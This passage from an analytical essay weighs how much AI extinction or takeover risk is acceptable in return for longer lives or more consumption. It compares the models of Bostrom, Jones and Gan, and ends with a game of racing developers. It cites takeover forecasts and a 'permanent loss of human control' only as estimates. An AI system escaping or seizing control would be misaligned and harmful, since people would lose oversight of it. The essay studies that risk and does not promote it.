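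When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is only a little better than fast growth. Longer lives make a much bigger difference because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A person risks death in exchange for a longer life, and the declining value of money does not affect this trade.

This explains most of the difference between Bostrom's and Jones's results. Bostrom's benefit is extra years of life, while Jones's is mostly extra consumption. If we put a life expectancy of 1,400 years into Jones's formula, with infinite consumption and a $\gamma$ of 2, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent. The rest of the difference comes mostly from discounting.

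### Can human choices supply the curvature?

Both calculations depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which can only be estimated from people's choices. Economists' estimates differ so much that they are compatible with almost opposite policies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also models growth and extinction, tries values of the coefficient from 0.7 to 2 and says that this range comfortably includes the reasonable estimates. If AI made consumption infinite, any value up to 1 would make every risk short of certain extinction worth taking, whereas a value of 2 would justify a risk of at most 7 per cent unless AI also lengthened lives.

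For years of life, the trouble is that nobody has faced a choice involving 1,400 of them. Suppose a woman is indifferent between ten more years for certain and a 60 per cent chance of 20. The function $T^{0.74}$ fits her choice, and so does

$$U(T) = 1-e^{-0.04T}$$

which has an upper limit. The first function gives a cut-off of 93 per cent for the launch and the second gives 20 per cent. Rabin's argument was a warning about this kind of extrapolation, since a curve that fits small gambles can be absurd for large ones.

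Bostrom notes that power functions like the first usually fit people's answers better. He also tries an exponential function like the second and gets broadly similar results. But he chooses its curvature so that the two functions match at the size of the prize, about 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years, and much of the agreement comes from matching them there. Matching them instead on the sort of choice that people can actually consider gives a very different answer, as the woman's two curves show.

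Some people may think that a life is complete after about 70 years and that more would add little, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. He replies that old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health. These patients clearly valued more time, even in poor health. But valuing one more year is very different from valuing another thousand, and no survey can measure how much a person would enjoy her nine-hundredth year.

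Answers about gambles with years of life may also reflect probability weighting or careless reading, as the racers' and climbers' answers may have. If we use an $\alpha$ from such answers to make a decision about everyone's survival, we could mistake a confused reply on a price list for a considered view about extinction.

### Whose lives count

The person-affecting premise does much of the work in Bostrom's calculation. Suppose somebody cares about the survival of later generations as much as about $F$ extra years of her own life. If only extinction would prevent those generations, launching is worthwhile for her if

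$$x < \frac{1360}{1400+F}$$

The cut-off is still 91 per cent when $F$ is 100, but it falls to 49 per cent at 1,400 and 9 per cent at 14,000. Concern for posterity therefore lowers the cut-off substantially only if it is strong.

The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out concern for people not yet born, although many people have it. Bostrom does argue that old people's love for their grandchildren favours a later launch, that young people's love for their parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and that the two roughly cancel out. This does not answer Häggström, because it covers only relatives who are already alive.

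If a slim chance of immortality had been available in 1800, people who counted only themselves could have used the same premise to justify risking the existence of everyone born since. Bostrom has told critics online that he would not call the person-affecting view correct all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks the consequences of that part are worth working out separately. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily miss it.

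Giving the future more weight does not always lower the acceptable risk. When Jones does so, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7 per cent to 3 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives and $\gamma$ is 2. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. The population in that example also grows faster for ever, which exaggerates the effect. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

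### Who gains and who decides

Many people have far more or less than the average of 40 years left to live. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the highest acceptable risk is about 87 per cent for someone with five years left and 31 per cent for someone with 70. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, it should favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

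That argument assumes that the worst off would receive the treatment. If only half the world did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 720 years and the cut-off for the average person would still be 94 per cent, but the cut-off for someone in the untreated half would be zero. Bostrom mentions that the leading country and the developers might benefit more than others, but he leaves this out of his analysis.

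A footnote in the paper allows the chance of catastrophe to represent the expected share of people who die. The simplest model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 people in every 100, with 1,400 years of life for the other three. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future would consider the first even worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

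Bostrom has replied that his simplest model shows only that, on its assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy if the risk were below 97 per cent. He does not take this to mean that such a risk is acceptable, and he built the later models because the simplest one ignores so much. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims very unequal. Both points are reasonable, but none of his formulas includes the moral considerations they rely on. In Jones's model, a one-in-ten chance of extinction is as bad as the death of a tenth of the population. Jones similarly acknowledges that many people feel differently, and that their feeling could justify accepting less risk.

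Häggström's main objection is about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports his point, because a surgeon who had correctly calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life would still need her permission. Bostrom answers that anyone can analyse a decision without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

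Asking people might produce a very different figure. Häggström imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects disbelief rather than an answer of 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He has no survey to support this, and judging by the people who refused the one-in-a-billion pill, her disbelief might not change much with the odds. But if permission is what matters, she can refuse even if her preferences are inconsistent.

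### One gamble that nobody can repeat

The long-run argument for maximising expected utility doesn't support these calculations. It applies when outcomes average out over many cases, as they do for an insurance company that covers thousands of houses. Humanity could launch a fatal AI only once, and everyone would share the same outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies even to a gamble taken only once, but it doesn't limit how curved a person's utility function can be. It also covers only one person's preferences. Combining the different utility functions of billions of people requires someone to decide how to weigh them against each other, which is a moral decision.

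Buchak would also allow a person to be cautious about utility itself. With her function $r(q) = q^2$ and every year counting equally, launching is worthwhile if

$$(1-x)^2 \times 1400 > 40$$

The cut-off is then 83 per cent, the same as with $\alpha = 0.5$. So someone who maximises expected utility but values later years less can make the same choice as someone who values every year equally but dislikes the gamble. Rejecting expected utility doesn't by itself produce a low limit, because a prize of 1,400 years outweighs quite a lot of either kind of caution.

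Irreversibility matters more in practice than the lack of repetition. A developer who waits can still launch next year, but nobody can undo a fatal launch. Bostrom allows for this in a version of his model where nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its chance of causing a catastrophe could start at any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers test it each time their work has reduced the danger by a further fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. Bostrom warns that the tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. Some expedition leaders on Everest had the same kind of rule, a turnaround time, but ignored it.

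### A ceiling instead of a price

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger below a fixed limit and to finish before a rival catches up. He does this without putting a value on a catastrophe. He compares the problem to a climb with a safety rule and a weather window, though he calls the analogy a reading aid and not part of the argument. Each day spent high on a mountain is dangerous, and so is each new stretch of the route. Similarly, an AI system can cause harm for as long as it operates, and each more capable system brings new dangers.

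The numbers in Gan's example come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually everything. The chance of catastrophe on the way, meaning a permanent loss of human control that might not kill everyone, is 75 per cent. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months. The ceiling on danger is about 5 per cent a month for three companies together.

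Without any safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if the companies devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

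He then proposes a plan that does keep them if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. Developers spend the first year on safety research alone, then repeat the 18 months of development at the original pace. By then, computers will have improved enough that development needs an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers get no service for the 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan reports both the risk and the loss but does not convert one into the other.

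A regulator can therefore use his method without knowing anyone's utility function. But somebody still has to choose the ceiling, and the method can't show whether the remaining 8 per cent is acceptable. If we treat it as a risk of extinction, it is above Jones's limits for a $\gamma$ of 2 when lifespans stay the same, and well below them when lifespans double. Bostrom would accept more in most cases.

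The risk figures also depend on a disputed starting estimate. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. He also shows that slowing development can increase the risk. One proposal sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which leaves less for development. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems, just as a climber who moves slowly under loose rock spends longer in danger.

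### From sport to AI

Risking one's life for a jump or a summit shows that a person can accept a real chance of death without being irrational. It provides much less support for society risking extinction by launching an AI, even for much larger benefits.

The risks differ greatly in size. A year of BASE jumping carries a 1.7 per cent chance of death by the older estimate, and three weeks on Denali about 0.3 per cent. As an example of a limit for one company, the AI Futures Project gives a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe a month. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, that limit would expose every person alive to 10,000 micromorts a month, as many as 25 jumps from Kjerag. Hardly anyone jumps that often, and those who come closest are the people who like jumping most.

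A climber also receives the benefit himself, can turn back, and risks few lives besides his own. His choice shows what risk he would accept on those terms, but it doesn't show what he would accept on behalf of a stranger. If he underestimates the danger, his choice is poor evidence even of what risk he would accept for himself.

People's refusal of danger imposed by others is a weak reason for society to reject every serious risk from AI. Starr estimated that people tolerate voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than imposed ones, but much of that gap reflects who chooses to take part. The standard implied by refusing the pill is too strict, since it would also rule out any medicine or power station that added the slightest risk.

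Nobody consented to ageing, and if superintelligence could end it, people who block a launch also impose many deaths on others who would have taken the chance. This is the best argument for Bostrom's comparison with surgery, but it depends on the launch being the only realistic cure. In his own model, the best delay is much longer if researchers first learn to slow ageing with ordinary medicine.

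The objection to imposed risk is still a good one if we understand it as a claim about permission. A person may reasonably insist on being asked before somebody else risks her life, even if she would have said yes. We can't answer that objection by estimating her utility function or by pointing out that she chooses to risk her life climbing. A vote might answer it, though it would still impose the risk the majority chose on everyone who voted against it.

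### What a developer's choice reveals

A few companies make most of the decisions that affect AI risk today, and nobody has voted on those decisions. *The Economics of p(doom)* raises the possibility that the people in charge are exceptionally tolerant of risk. If so, their choices would be as poor a guide to everyone else's preferences as a BASE jumper's. But we can't assume that they are taking the amount of risk they prefer.

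Suppose two developers each lose 100 if there is a catastrophe. If both slow down, they share the market and gain 15 each, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent. If both race, they still gain 15 each, but the chance is 20 per cent. If only one races, it gains 30, the other gains nothing, and the chance is 15 per cent.

If both developers slow down, each gets $15-5 = 10$. If only one races, it gets $30-15 = 15$ and the other gets $0-15 = -15$. If both race, each gets $15-20 = -5$. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down, as in the helmet table.

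Each developer would prefer a shared slowdown with a 5 per cent risk to a race with a 20 per cent risk. But because its rival was racing, it could only choose between 15 per cent and 20. Its decision shows only that it will accept five more percentage points of risk for a gain of 15, not that it finds a 20 per cent risk acceptable, as an observer who relied on revealed preference might conclude.

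In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, he argued that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. A developer in the position just described could sincerely want that time and still continue at full speed, because it would do worse by slowing down alone.

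Amodei's call for a slowdown may have other explanations. He may have changed his mind, as Häggström described an earlier essay of his as insisting that pushing ahead was the only way to go. Or he may believe that the danger is small enough to continue but large enough that a little more time is worthwhile. A slowdown may also benefit a company near the front by stopping others from overtaking it. And it is easy to say that everyone should slow down, just as it was easy for Don Awrey to promise to wear a helmet, a promise he broke.

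Developers who sincerely want a slowdown could fail to get one. Bostrom points out that a company with a clear lead could use some of it to work on safety without anyone else's agreement, but that leads are now a few months at most. He warns that an international agreement could become a prisoner's dilemma in which some countries cheat, or could shift development to less careful developers. So a developer that continues may want a slowdown but doubt that a particular one would work.

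We would learn more about a developer's preferences from whether it supports an enforceable rule than from its decision to continue. A developer in the example above would vote for a binding limit on both companies even though it would never slow down alone, whereas one that preferred the 20 per cent risk would vote against the limit. Support would be most informative if the rule would make the developer lose its lead, because then it could not be supporting the rule just to hold its rivals back.
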